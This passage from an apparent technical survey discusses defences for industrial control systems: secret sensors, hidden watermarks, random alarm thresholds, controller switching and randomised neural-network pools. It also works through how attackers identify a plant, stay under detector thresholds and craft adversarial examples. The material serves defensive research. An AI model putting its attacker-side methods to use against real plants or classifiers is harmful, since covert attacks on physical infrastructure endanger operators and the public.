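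This defence, too, is weaker when the plant is quiet. If the operator expects x to be near zero, he also expects d_k x to be near zero whatever d_k is, so an attacker can report values near zero without knowing d_k. The design works better if the auxiliary system responds to something that is never near zero, such as the total water level. A watermark would also help, because the attacker could read it in the commands but would not know how strongly the auxiliary system responds to it.

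### A sensor that becomes unpredictable under attack

The attacker can also learn from the extra sensors. In the simple example, he knows from the main sensor that the plant is at 10. If the extra sensor reads 13, then d_k must be about 1.3, and he can subtract 13. One hidden number is therefore too few. In the tank simulation, the defender drew 32 hidden numbers at every step and the attacker had two extra readings, but he could still infer something about the hidden numbers from them.

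The "nonlinear" design adds a term to the extra sensors to make them less informative:

r(k) = E q(k) + D_k x(k) + N_k h(x(k)) + noise

The function h is close to zero while the plant is near its normal state, and grows quickly when something moves the plant away from that state. N_k is another random matrix, which the defender can reproduce from the seed. The attacker knows h and the distribution of N_k, but not the value of N_k.

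Suppose that h(x) = x² and that N_k is a random number of typical size 1. The new term is about 0.01 when x is 0.1, which hardly matters, but about 100 when the attacker has pushed x to 10. If he then estimates d_k by dividing the extra reading by 10, he is typically off by about 10. He already knew d_k to within about 0.5, so he learns almost nothing from the reading. The defender knows N_k and can allow for the term.

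Griffioen and colleagues measured this effect with Fisher information, which describes how precisely someone can estimate hidden numbers from a set of readings. They proved that as h grows, the attacker's information falls towards what he had before he read anything. In the tank simulation, with 0.2 volts added to the pump commands, the extra term reduced the attacker's information, and higher powers of x reduced it further.

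How the defender chooses the random matrices also affects detection. Random matrices optimised to make the readings as informative as possible to the defender produced a much larger detection statistic than simple ones with independent entries.

The extra term hides the random matrices, but an attacker does not have to use them. He can still discard the real readings and send what he thinks the operator expects. The term also makes the defender's state estimate more approximate, because his filter treats h as linear near the current estimate. This approximation gets worse the further the plant is from that estimate. A fault or a large legitimate disturbance would make the extra sensors' readings as erratic as an attack does.

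### Hiding a record in another signal's noise

Arvind Sundaram and Hany Abdel-Khalik, nuclear engineers at Purdue University, proposed another kind of secret in *Covert Cognizance* (2021). They wanted to defend against an insider with an accurate computer model of the whole reactor. Their method hides information about one part of the reactor in the noise of signals from another part. The hidden record should leave the process undisturbed and be invisible to anyone who does not know how to read it. If an attacker falsifies the signal from the first part, it no longer matches the hidden record.

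In a simplified version, a device at the plant could record whether a temperature is above normal by altering a flow reading that has noise of about 0.1. The device generates a secret sequence of +1s and −1s from a seed. If the temperature is high, it adds 0.01 times this sequence to the flow readings; otherwise, it subtracts the same amount. The operator multiplies the readings' noise by the same sequence and averages the result. After 1,000 steps, the average is +0.01 or −0.01, with an error of about 0.003. An eavesdropper without the seed could detect only a 1% increase in the variance of the noise, and would need about 80,000 steps and a very accurate value for the normal variance to do so.

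Secretly changing a system's parameters can catch a covert attack that watermarking misses. The attacker subtracts his effect from the temperature and flow readings, but the noise in the flow readings still carries information about the true temperature. If he replaces the noise as well, that information disappears, which also exposes him. A perfect model of the reactor's physics would not help him, because the physics does not determine the secret sequence of parameter changes.

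However, an attacker who knows the seed and the method of hiding can write a false record that agrees with the false temperature. The claim that the defence resists an attacker with a perfect model therefore holds only if the model covers the reactor but not the secret part of the defence. It is reasonable to assume that an engineer with the reactor's design files doesn't know the secret part, but risky to assume this of an insider who maintains the device.

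Sundaram and Abdel-Khalik tested the idea on simulated reactor signals, which can show that the record is readable and that the process runs normally, but not that nobody will find the record. The device also has to measure the temperature before the attacker falsifies it, so it would not expose someone who heats the sensor. A well-hidden record also takes time to read. At ten steps a second, the simplified version needs 100 seconds for one yes-or-no answer, while one of the attacks on Teixeira and colleagues' water tanks was over in 25 seconds.

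### Random alarm thresholds

A defender can also keep the alarm threshold secret and change it from time to time. The threshold affects only the detector, so the control loop runs as before and the attacker cannot work out the current setting from the plant's signals.

Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, treat the choice of detector threshold as a game. The attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector and the list of possible thresholds. He falsifies sensor readings to do as much harm as possible without causing an alarm, and gains nothing if he causes one. The defender wants to keep both the harm and the number of false alarms low. He does not know which part of the plant the attacker is after, so he assigns a probability to each target, including the possibility that there is no attacker.

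Let τ be the average number of steps between false alarms, which is longer for a higher threshold. False alarms cost the defender c/τ. Let τ₁ be the second-highest option, τ₂ the highest, and I the expected harm from the largest attack that τ₂ would miss. The defender has a reason to mix thresholds exactly when

c/τ₁ ≤ c/τ₂ + I

If the expected harm from an attack is too small, the false alarms outweigh it, and the defender should always use the highest threshold. In a simulation of four water tanks, c was 43,200 and the two highest options were 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, so mixing thresholds is worthwhile if the expected harm is at least 0.39.

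The defender could choose from six intervals between false alarms, ranging from 10 steps to a million. When all four tanks were equally likely targets, the best strategy never used the two shortest intervals. The table shows the other four. Harm is the square of the change in water level, scaled so that the largest hidden attack has a value of 6.

| Steps between false alarms | Probability of this threshold | Largest attack it misses | Chance that such an attack stays hidden | Attacker's expected gain |
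|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 6 | 50% | 3 |

The defender chooses the probabilities so that the attacker expects to gain 3 whichever attack size he picks. He would gain 6 against a threshold fixed at the highest setting. A fixed threshold of 1,000 steps would also limit him to 3, but at half a second per step it would cause a false alarm about every 8 minutes. The random mixture causes one about every 31 minutes on average. That is still too often for most control rooms, though Umsonst and colleagues chose the costs only for illustration.

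The result depends heavily on the rule that a detected attacker gains nothing. That rule fits an intruder who has spent years getting in and wants to stay, and a plant whose operators can stop an attack at once. An attacker who needs only 25 seconds to empty a tank may not care about an alarm at the end. The analysis also assumes that the attacker finishes before the threshold next changes. In the simulation, the attack took 1,000 steps, or just over eight minutes. A factory that works in batches could meet this condition by choosing a new threshold before each batch.

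Random thresholds work only against attacks that leave a residue. An exact covert attack would pass all six.

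## Can switching between controllers stop an attacker from identifying them?

A secret change can expose an attacker who already has a model, and it might also stop an attacker from building one. The defender prepares several controllers and switches among them in an order that depends on the seed, so anyone who records the loop gets data from a mixture of controllers. Switching controllers is easier than changing the plant because the defender only has to load different numbers, not move valves or add equipment.

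### What a single fitted model recovers

Take the one-state plant with a coefficient of 0.9 and noise of about 0.1, and give the defender two controllers, u = −0.3x and u = −0.7x. The first leaves 60% of any disturbance after each step and the second leaves 20%. If the defender tosses a coin at every step to choose between them, the loop obeys

x(k+1) = m(k) x(k) + w(k)

where m(k) is either 0.6 or 0.2. An attacker who records the states and fits one number by least squares computes

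m̂ = Σ x(k+1) x(k) / Σ x(k)²

Putting the first equation into the second gives

m̂ = Σ m(k) x(k)² / Σ x(k)² + Σ w(k) x(k) / Σ x(k)²

The last term shrinks towards zero as the recording gets longer, because the noise is unrelated to the state. The rest is an average of the two modes that weights each step by x(k)². The coin is also unrelated to the state, so neither mode gets extra weight and the estimate settles at 0.4. The controller u = −0.5x would produce the same loop, but the defender does not have that controller.

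Mavridis, Kanellopoulos, Sandberg and Johansson (2024) built a defence on this effect. With several states, each mode has a matrix M_i and a probability p_i, and least squares recovers only the weighted average:

M̂ → p₁M₁ + p₂M₂ + …

A longer recording does not help this attacker, because his estimate converges on the wrong answer.

### When the average misleads

An average can still be a useful model for the attacker. Suppose a disturbance pushes the state to 10. With a new coin toss at every step, the state averages 4 after one step, 1.6 after two and 0.64 after three, as the attacker would predict by multiplying by 0.4 at each step. Any single run will differ, but his forecast has no consistent error. The defender can make the average path differ from the forecast only by correlating the modes in time, so that the present mode tends to continue. Engineers call the loop a Markov jump system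 if the chance of each next mode depends only on the present one.

Correlation also changes the attacker's estimate. If the defender holds each mode for a long time, the state varies more under the 0.6 mode, so those steps carry more weight in the fit and the estimate settles at 0.44. The estimate equals the probability-weighted average only when the mode is unrelated to the current state. The table compares the attacker's forecasts with the true average state after a push to 10.

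| Steps after the push | Forecast, new mode every step | True average | Forecast, one mode held | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

An attacker whose model is wrong may still go undetected. If he cannot read the commands and replaces the sensor readings with a simulation based on 0.4, the error measured by a detector that knows the current mode is 0.2 times the previous fake reading. When the plant is near zero, this raises the average squared residue by only about 5%. Secret changes to the plant have the same weakness.

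### Keeping a switching loop stable

Switching can destabilise a plant even if every controller is safe by itself. Take two loops with two states each, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

M₁ = [0.5 2; 0 0.5] and M₂ = [0.5 0; 2 0.5]

The state returns to zero under either loop if the defender never switches. If the defender alternates between the loops, starting with M₁, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), then to (1, 4.25), and keeps growing.

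Mavridis and his co-authors work with mean-square stability, which means that the average of the squared state stays bounded. For one state and independent draws, this average follows

E[x(k+1)²] = (p₁m₁² + p₂m₂²) E[x(k)²] + noise variance

so the loop is stable if the term in brackets is below 1. In the coin-toss example it is 0.2. For M₁ and M₂ drawn by coin toss, the average square more than doubles at every step.

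The condition can be met even if one mode is unstable by itself. A mode with m = 1.2 is unstable, but if the defender tosses a coin at each step to choose between it and a mode with m = 0.4, the bracket is 0.8 and the loop is stable in the mean-square sense. If the defender holds each chosen mode for two steps, the corresponding figure is 1.05 and the loop is unstable. The condition also limits only an average, so individual runs can be much worse. In about one in a thousand sequences of ten tosses, the coin picks the unstable mode every time and a disturbance grows by a factor of six. A plant with hard safety limits therefore needs a stricter condition.

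Within the stable range, the defender can choose the probabilities by optimisation, as Mavridis and his co-authors do. The defender needs modes that differ enough to mislead the attacker, but control worsens as they move further apart. If control is measured by the average of x² + u², tossing a coin between −0.3x and −0.7x is 8% worse than always using −0.5x. With −0.1x and −0.9x, the attacker's fitted value of 0.4 is twice as far from either mode as before, and control is 39% worse than with −0.5x alone.

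### Recovering the separate modes

The deception works against an attacker who fits a single linear model, but he can detect the switching in other ways. If he plots each state against the one before, the points lie around two lines with slopes of 0.6 and 0.2. Noise blurs the lines together near zero, but after a push to 10 the next state is near 6 or near 2, so the two modes are easy to see. Without any pushes, he can check whether his model's errors are larger when the state is larger. In the coin-toss example, he would need several thousand steps to detect the switching this way, which takes several minutes at ten steps a second.

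Engineers have studied this problem for decades under the name of switched-system identification, because many ordinary machines change modes. One family of methods removes the unknown order of the modes by algebra. Without noise, every step of the example satisfies

[x(k+1) − 0.6 x(k)] [x(k+1) − 0.2 x(k)] = 0

because one of the brackets is zero whichever mode is in force. Multiplied out, this becomes

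x(k+1)² − 0.8 x(k+1) x(k) + 0.12 x(k)² = 0

The attacker can fit the coefficients 0.8 and 0.12 to the whole recording as if there were only one mode, then factorise to get 0.6 and 0.2. Noise makes the fit harder, and the number of coefficients grows quickly as modes and states are added.

Other methods sort the data into groups and fit a model to each. Mavridis and Johansson (2024), two of the four researchers behind the averaging defence, present one in *Real-time Hybrid System Identification with Online Deterministic Annealing*. It runs two calculations at once. The slower one divides the possible states and commands into regions and adds regions as needed, so the user need not know the number of modes. The faster one updates each region's equations with every new observation. The method is for machines whose mode depends on their state, as when a robot's foot touches the ground. A seed-driven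 defence has no such regions, so an attacker could not use this method unchanged.

*Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Poor, 2022) comes closer to what an attacker needs. Its algorithm takes many short recordings, each produced by one of several unknown systems, without labels showing which. These can be segments of one long recording, such as a car's sensor log that mixes driving straight, slowing down and turning. The algorithm first compares the recordings' statistics, in particular how strongly the state varies and how each state relates to the next. It groups similar recordings and fits a rough model to each group. Then it uses these models to classify further recordings and refits each model to the enlarged group.

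For systems with d states, Chen and Poor prove that the final error shrinks roughly as √(d/T), where T is the total length of all the recordings. This is nearly as good as with labelled segments, and a segment can be much shorter than d steps. *Tensor Decompositions Meet Control Theory* (2023) gives a different algorithm that works with trajectories about as short as theory allows.

A defender can try to prevent the conditions that these methods require. Chen and Poor assume that the attacker reads the full state and that each segment comes from one mode. The attacker therefore has to find where the mode changes, which is harder when holding times vary at random. The method in *Observer-based switched-linear system identification* (2021) does not need direct readings of the state, but each mode must last long enough, and the inputs must be rich enough, to reveal the dynamics. Mavridis and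 Johansson's method requires similar richness within every mode, so a mode that the defender uses rarely, or only when the plant's signals vary little, is the hardest to recover.

### Switching can give away the plant

An attacker who also reads the commands has a much easier task. He can divide the command by the state to get −0.3 or −0.7, which identifies the active controller after one step and lets him label the whole recording. Shi, Mazhar and De Schutter (2022) examined the case where the mode is known at every step in *Finite-sample analysis of identification of switched linear systems*. If every mode is stable, their bound on the estimation error depends only logarithmically on how the switching is set up, so the defender gains little against this attacker by switching faster.

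Worse, the switching helps him to identify the plant. A single fixed controller gave an eavesdropper only one equation for the plant's two coefficients, a and b. With two controllers he gets two:

a − 0.3b = 0.6

a − 0.7b = 0.2

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 1, and then a = 0.9. Engineers have long switched controllers on purpose to identify a plant in operation. With noise, the eavesdropper's typical error in b after N steps is about 4.5/√N, so he can get within 0.1 in 2,000 steps and within 0.01 in 200,000, without disturbing anything. At ten steps a second, that takes just over three minutes and about five and a half hours, respectively. If the controllers are further apart, at −0.1x and −0.9x, he needs less than a quarter of the time.

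Switching controllers can therefore confuse an attacker who sees only the sensors, but it can also let one who eavesdrops on the whole network learn the plant model needed for a covert attack. A defender who switches controllers should at least encrypt the commands.

### Choosing modes by entropy

Kanellopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense Control Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, switch the actuators and sensors in use and measure the defence by its entropy:

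H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is zero if the defender always uses the same mode and highest if all modes are equally likely. But some modes control the plant better than others. Let V_i be the cost of bringing the plant to rest with mode i, counting the squares of the states and commands. A defender who minimises the average cost minus δ times the entropy (with natural logarithms) should choose

p_i = e^(−V_i/δ) / Σ e^(−V_j/δ)

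The weight δ sets how strongly the defender favours unpredictability over low cost. If two modes have costs of 1 and 2 and δ is 0.25, the defender uses the lower-cost mode 98% of the time, for an average cost of 1.02 and an entropy of 0.13 bits. With δ = 4, the defender uses it 56% of the time, which raises the entropy to 0.99 bits and the average cost to 1.44. Kanellopoulos and Vamvoudakis prove stability, bound the loss of performance, and test the method on a simulated aircraft.

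Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the next mode, not how hard it is to identify the modes. A coin toss between loops of 0.41 and 0.39 has the same entropy as one between 0.6 and 0.2, but an attacker could treat the first pair as a single mode without noticing any difference. The formula also ignores order. If a defender alternated between two modes, each would be used half the time, so the formula would give a full bit of entropy even though the next mode was always predictable.

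Wu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Malicious Attacks*, applied the entropy rule to a simulation of three connected water tanks with two pumps. Either pump alone can control the levels, so there are three modes. The rule used the first pump 38% of the time, the second 15% and both together 47%. The entropy of this split is 1.45 bits out of a possible 1.58, but an attacker who always guesses "both" is right almost half the time. Even without an attack, the control cost was higher than with the best fixed controller, a sacrifice that Wu and colleagues call unavoidable.

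The printed algorithm calculates the probabilities but then activates the mode with the lowest cost instead of choosing one at random, so anybody with a model of the plant could predict the choice. The simulation does switch at random.

The defence against an attack in progress is more developed. When a detector raises an alarm, a set of parallel estimators identifies which pumps are receiving false commands, and the defender drops every mode that uses them. In one test without this step, the defender stopped using the mode that ran only the compromised first pump, but later switched to the mode that ran both pumps. With the step, the defender used only the second pump and the tanks recovered. Only one mode was then left, so the defender could no longer switch.

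If the attacker controls both pumps, no clean mode remains. For this case, Wu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, treating the problem as a game in which the defender minimises a cost function and the attacker maximises it. In the simulation, this controller restored the levels. But it learns by adding probing noise to the commands, and that noise would also help an eavesdropper identify the plant. No attacker in these tests tries to identify anything, so the tests provide evidence about how switching affects performance and about recovery from false commands, but hardly any about concealment.

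### Camouflage while the controller is learning

A controller that is still learning has to try varied commands, and the results are useful data for an eavesdropper. In *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, Mukherjee and Adetola (2021) consider an attacker who records this data and later uses it for a covert attack. The defender doesn't know the plant's equations either, so they can't plan a false model in advance.

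Instead, he adds a secret feedback signal ψ at a point inside the actuator that the attacker cannot reach. In continuous time, the plant obeys

dx/dt = A x + B (u + ψ), with ψ = f(t) x

The attacker records x and u but not ψ, so the plant appears to have the matrix A + B f(t). The defender measures ψ and includes it in his learning equations, so he still finds the best controller for the true plant.

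Learning a controller with the camouflage takes more data. With n states and m commands, ordinary learning has n(n+1)/2 + nm unknowns, and the camouflage adds another nm. For a simulated power grid with 16 states and four commands, the total rises from 200 to 264. Mukherjee and Adetola lengthened the exploration from 5 seconds to 8. A few of the learned gains were then off by 2–3%, with no visible loss of control. The covert attack showed up in the measured frequencies.

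Their more detailed test, on six linked agents, is less convincing. There the camouflage was

f(t) = 0.3 (sin t + cos t + 0.02)

and the simulated attacker's model was wrong by 0.612. The paper presents this as a worst case for the defender, but it includes a scaling factor of 2, and f never exceeds 0.43. A smaller error would have made the attack harder to see. The choice of f is also a poor one for long recordings. Over a full cycle of 6.3 seconds it averages only 0.006, so an attacker who fits one model to a few cycles would probably come close to the true plant. Averaging, which misled the attacker when the defender switched controllers, would here remove most of the camouflage.

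The attacker could also keep listening after the learning ends and the camouflage is gone. He would learn the controller K from the commands and the closed loop A − BK from the states. If he already knows B, as Mukherjee and Adetola assume, he can add BK back to get A.

### Disturbing the data on purpose

Some recent work calculates a misleading signal directly instead of switching between a list of modes. In *Optimal Unpredictable Control for Linear Systems*, Qu, He and colleagues (2025) add random commands and optimise their distribution to make the plant's future outputs hard to predict. They also calculate how much this randomness degrades the control. Like the added noise discussed earlier, the random commands may make the plant's equations easier to identify.

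*Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) considers an attacker who learns the most damaging attack from recorded data. The defender adds feedback that distorts the data, so that the attacker instead learns a less harmful attack the defender chose in advance. The defender also tries to keep the added feedback small, because it moves the loop away from its normal behaviour. Steering the attacker towards a chosen attack is a narrower goal than general confusion and may be a better one, though the defender has to guess what the attacker is trying to learn.

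An attacker who notices the deception can allow for it. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds to the usual control cost a term that measures how strongly the observations would point to deception. The defender gives up some control performance to mislead the observer. In the paper's simulations, an observer who kept running a statistical test as the data came in had a probability close to 1 of missing the deception.

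### How often to change

How long a mode can safely last depends on how quickly an attacker can learn it. For n states and N steps in one mode, his typical error is roughly

c √(n/N)

where c depends on the loop. Let ε be the largest error at which his model would still be useful to him. For the faked readings that Khojasteh and colleagues studied, ε is √(δ/P), as derived earlier. The defender should therefore end the mode before

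N = c² n / ε²

In the one-state loop, c² is 1 − m². With m = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds at ten steps a second. If the defender can tolerate ε = 0.01, the limit is 6,400 steps, or almost 11 minutes. A detector that catches errors one-tenth the size therefore permits a rotation period 100 times as long, so improving the detector may be more worthwhile than switching faster.

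It is sensible to switch modes well before the limit, because the formula gives a typical error and some attackers will get closer by luck. After 16 steps the typical error is 0.2, but an attacker has about a 38% chance of being within 0.1. A good estimate is of little use when the mode is about to end, because the attacker has to identify the mode and finish the attack before the next switch.

Stability sets a limit in the other direction. Each switch can multiply a measure of the plant's stored disturbance by up to μ, and each step within a mode reduces it by at least a fraction β. Wu and colleagues show that the loop is stable if modes last, on average, longer than

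ln μ / (−ln(1 − β))

steps, rounded up. With μ = 4 and β = 0.1 that is 14 steps. In the earlier example, M₁ and M₂ are safe in any order if the defender holds each for at least five steps. If the minimum for stability is longer than the maximum for secrecy, no rotation period works and the defender has to design modes that are more compatible.

Each switch may also harm the defender. In *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023) study web systems where every switch causes the defender some loss and the attacker sees all past configurations. Their algorithms did well in tests on real vulnerability data. However, they cite a proof that when the attacker adapts, no strategy can guarantee that the defender's shortfall relative to the best fixed configuration will grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

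### Why old modes should not return

The limit of 64 steps assumes that the attacker starts with no data each time the controller switches. If a mode comes back, he can add the new data to the old. Suppose the defender alternates between the 0.6 and 0.2 loops, holding each for 16 steps. After one such period in the 0.6 loop, the attacker's error for that loop is 0.2. After 100 periods in each loop, he has 1,600 steps of data from the 0.6 loop, and if he has sorted the segments correctly, his error is 0.02. Those 200 periods take five minutes and 20 seconds. With 100 modes instead of two, collecting the same amount of data from each would still take only about four and a half hours.

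Chen and Poor's algorithm does this sorting and pooling. In a quiet one-state plant the sorting is unreliable, because even an attacker who knows both loops exactly can identify the active one from 16 observed states only about 80% of the time. He would need about 50 steps to be right 95% of the time. If he can also read the commands, he needs only one step.

Once the attacker has catalogued the modes, he only has to recognise which one is in use. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2024), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set*, derive upper and lower limits on the number of observations this takes. In a related setting, Sun and Jadbabaie (2024), in *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control*, found a limit on observations that does not grow with the number of states. Estimating a new mode takes longer in a larger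 plant, so a large plant's size gives it some protection the first time it uses a mode, but much less when the mode returns.

The defender can avoid repeating controllers by using the seed to generate a new one each time, from a range that he has shown to be stable under switching. An attacker then can't build a catalogue of controllers. But the plant stays the same under every controller, so an eavesdropper who reads both states and commands can still estimate A and B from the entire recording, and the variety of controllers makes that data richer. The defender has to change the plant itself to make old recordings useless for a covert attack.

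## Does rotating or randomising neural networks stop attackers who probe them?

If part of a controller is a neural network, an attacker may not need to identify the loop's equations. He can instead look for a small change to the sensor readings or camera image that makes the network choose a wrong action. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A fixed network responds to the same input in the same way, so an adversarial example that works once keeps working until somebody replaces the network.

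Several defences rotate networks or pick one at random for each input. Their designers tested most of them on image classifiers, and many of the good results did not hold up against attacks designed for the particular defence.

### How attackers find misleading inputs

A very simple network might add up 1,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and report a stop sign if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Nobody would notice, but all the changes push the total in the same direction, moving it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by only 0.03.

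A real network is more complex than a simple sum, but an attacker who has its weights can compute the gradient, which describes how strongly each input value affects the output near the current input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to change the input in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and keeping the total change within a limit. The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong output.

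An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by sending slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. The attacker can also train a copy of the network and run a gradient attack on the copy, as Behzadan and Hsu did with cart-pole controllers.

Attacks developed on a copy of a network can work against the original because an input that fools one network often fools others, which researchers call transfer. This plausibly happens because networks trained for the same task learn the same fragile patterns in the data, though no complete theory explains it. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) cites earlier work in which even networks trained on separate parts of the data shared many weaknesses.

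### How much a pool can help

Suppose the defender has n networks and chooses one at random for each input. The attacker makes an input for one of them. It always fools that network and fools each of the others with probability t, so its chance of success is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) t

| Networks in the pool | t = 0.8 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 60% | 36% |
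| 20 | 81% | 53% | 24% |
| 100 | 80% | 51% | 21% |

If t is 0.8, going from five networks to 100 hardly helps. A defender with five networks gains far more by making them different enough to bring t down to 0.2.

These figures are for a single decision, but a controller makes many. If it draws a new network ten times a second, an input that fools two of five networks will cause at least one wrong command within a second 99.4% of the time. One wrong command hardly affects a large water tank, but it could make a drone hit something.

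The formula also assumes the attacker targets only one network. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises pools of three to six known networks because an attacker may find one input that misleads them all.

### MTDeep

MTDeep, the system that Sengupta and colleagues built, chooses among different networks with probabilities calculated from game theory. The defender first trains several networks for the same task, then makes an attack for each one and measures how often it fools every network in the pool. For handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of test images, the pool had a convolutional, a plain and a recurrent network. FGSM attacks fooled them at these rates:

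| Network in use | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the plain network | Attack made for the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Plain | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Recurrent | 64% | 76% | 90% |

The defender then estimates α, the probability that an input comes from an attacker, and chooses the mixture of networks that maximises

α × (accuracy under the attacker's best attack) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on ordinary inputs)

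The calculation assumes that the attacker has learned by watching how often the defender uses each network, but doesn't know which one will handle a given input. If α is 0, the defender always uses the convolutional network, which is right 99.1% of the time. If α is 1, the defender uses the convolutional network for 27% of inputs, the plain network for 6% and the recurrent network for 67%. The attacker then succeeds about 71% of the time whichever attack he picks, compared with 88% against the best single network and 75% against an equal mixture.

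For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the pool had six well-known networks. The attacks were "universal" perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any photograph. The best mixture used only four of the six networks and classified 42% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 22% for the best single network.

In a third test, the three digit-recognition networks had undergone adversarial training, meaning that their training data included misleading inputs with correct labels. The paper reports that attacks fooled MTDeep about 24% of the time and the best single network 20%. That can't be right, because MTDeep could use the best network every time. The 24% is close to what an equal mixture would give, and the paper's own rates imply that attacks should fool the best mixture only 16% of the time. But the rates for the strongest attack come from just 20 images,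 so all these figures are uncertain.

MTDeep's guarantee covers only the attacks on the defender's list. Each attack on these lists targeted one network, and none targeted the whole pool.

### Morphence

Morphence replaces its networks as it runs. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes the original and an improved version. The defender starts with one accurate base network, makes n copies and adds random noise to the weights of each. The defender then retrains each copy on a differently altered version of the training data, for example with the images shifted or rotated, until its accuracy is close to the base network's. Some of the copies then get adversarial training.

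Morphence keeps a pool of networks and answers each input with the prediction of the most confident one. After a set number of queries, the defender replaces the whole pool with another prepared in advance. The experiments used pools of ten networks and replaced them every 1,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the most-confident rule led the original Morphence to send nearly all PGD inputs to networks without adversarial training, because those networks gave wrong answers with high confidence. Morphence-2.0 adds a detector that sends unusual-looking inputs to the adversarially trained networks and ordinary ones to the rest. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images each system classified correctly, with nine of the ten networks adversarially trained. SPSA is an attack that uses only queries.

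| Attack | One ordinary network | One adversarially trained network | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 75 | 83 | 83 |
| FGSM | 20 | 37 | 39 | 47 |
| PGD | 10 | 14 | 10 | 28 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 41 | 45 |
| SPSA | 39 | 59 | 63 | 70 |

On MNIST, Morphence-2.0 correctly classified 99.6% of clean images and 86–98% of attacked ones. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images to some extent, but both versions of Morphence avoid most of that loss.

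The robustness figures are less convincing. Amich and colleagues computed the three gradient attacks against the base network, which is not in the pool, so the tests mainly measure how well attacks transfer from that network to the pool. The Carlini–Wagner result is probably the most misleading, because the method makes only the smallest change that fools the base network, and a slightly different network will often still classify the image correctly. An attacker who expected a pool would make a larger change.

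FGSM inputs made for one CIFAR-10 copy fooled another 95% of the time when all the copies had trained on the same images, and 86% of the time when each had trained on its own altered set. By the formula above, a system that chose at random among ten copies with t = 0.86 would still be fooled 87% of the time. Using adversarial training on some of the copies reduced transfer further.

Replacing the pool also helped much less on the harder CIFAR-10 images than on MNIST. When Amich and colleagues sent later pools the SPSA inputs that had fooled the first one, 87% failed on MNIST but only 21% failed on CIFAR-10.

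A control loop would use up pools of networks quickly. At ten steps a second, 1,000 queries take 100 seconds, so the defender would have to train and check ten new networks in that time or reuse old ones.

### An independent test

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested MTDeep, Morphence and two other moving-target defences on Android and Windows malware detectors. In one attack, they trained four different kinds of model to copy the detector's answers, made inputs to mislead the copies, and sent the detector only those that fooled at least three. On the two Android data sets, this got past the weakest defences 96% of the time. On the Windows data, where the attacker could add features to a program but not remove any, the attack's highest success rate was 42%.

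A query attack did better. It copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the detector classified it as harmless. Its average success rate across all the defences tested, including some static ones, was 69–90%, depending on the data set. It evaded most defences within 100 to 150 queries.

MTDeep did badly because its calculation selected the same network for every input, so it never switched. Morphence did better, but Rashid and Such worked out its replacement schedule by sending the same program thousands of times and noting when the answer changed. An attacker who knows that the pool lasts about 1,000 queries can finish well before it changes. Rashid and Such recommend timing the changes independently of users' queries. A control loop already does this, because the plant sends an input at every step, so a query limit works as a timer.

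StratDef, which mixes different kinds of model such as decision trees and neural networks, held up best overall. This fits the pool calculation. But Rashid and Such designed StratDef themselves, and their strongest query attack often got past it too. Malware also gives an attacker an easier task than a control system does in one respect, because he can add any number of useless features to a program, whereas a sensor reading has to stay plausible.

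### Gradient masking

A defence can stop gradient attacks without making the network any harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a designer rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 before the network receives it. A tiny change to a reading then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and tells the attacker nothing. Misleading inputs still exist, and changing a reading by 0.1 may be enough to produce one. The attacker can get round the defence by computing the gradient as if the rounding did not exist.

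Randomness can also mask gradients. If the network changes at every query, each gradient is the useful gradient plus a random error. An attacker who follows a single gradient may go the wrong way, but he can average gradients from many queries to reduce the error, as an eavesdropper does with noisy commands.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce their robustness below the level their designers had claimed.

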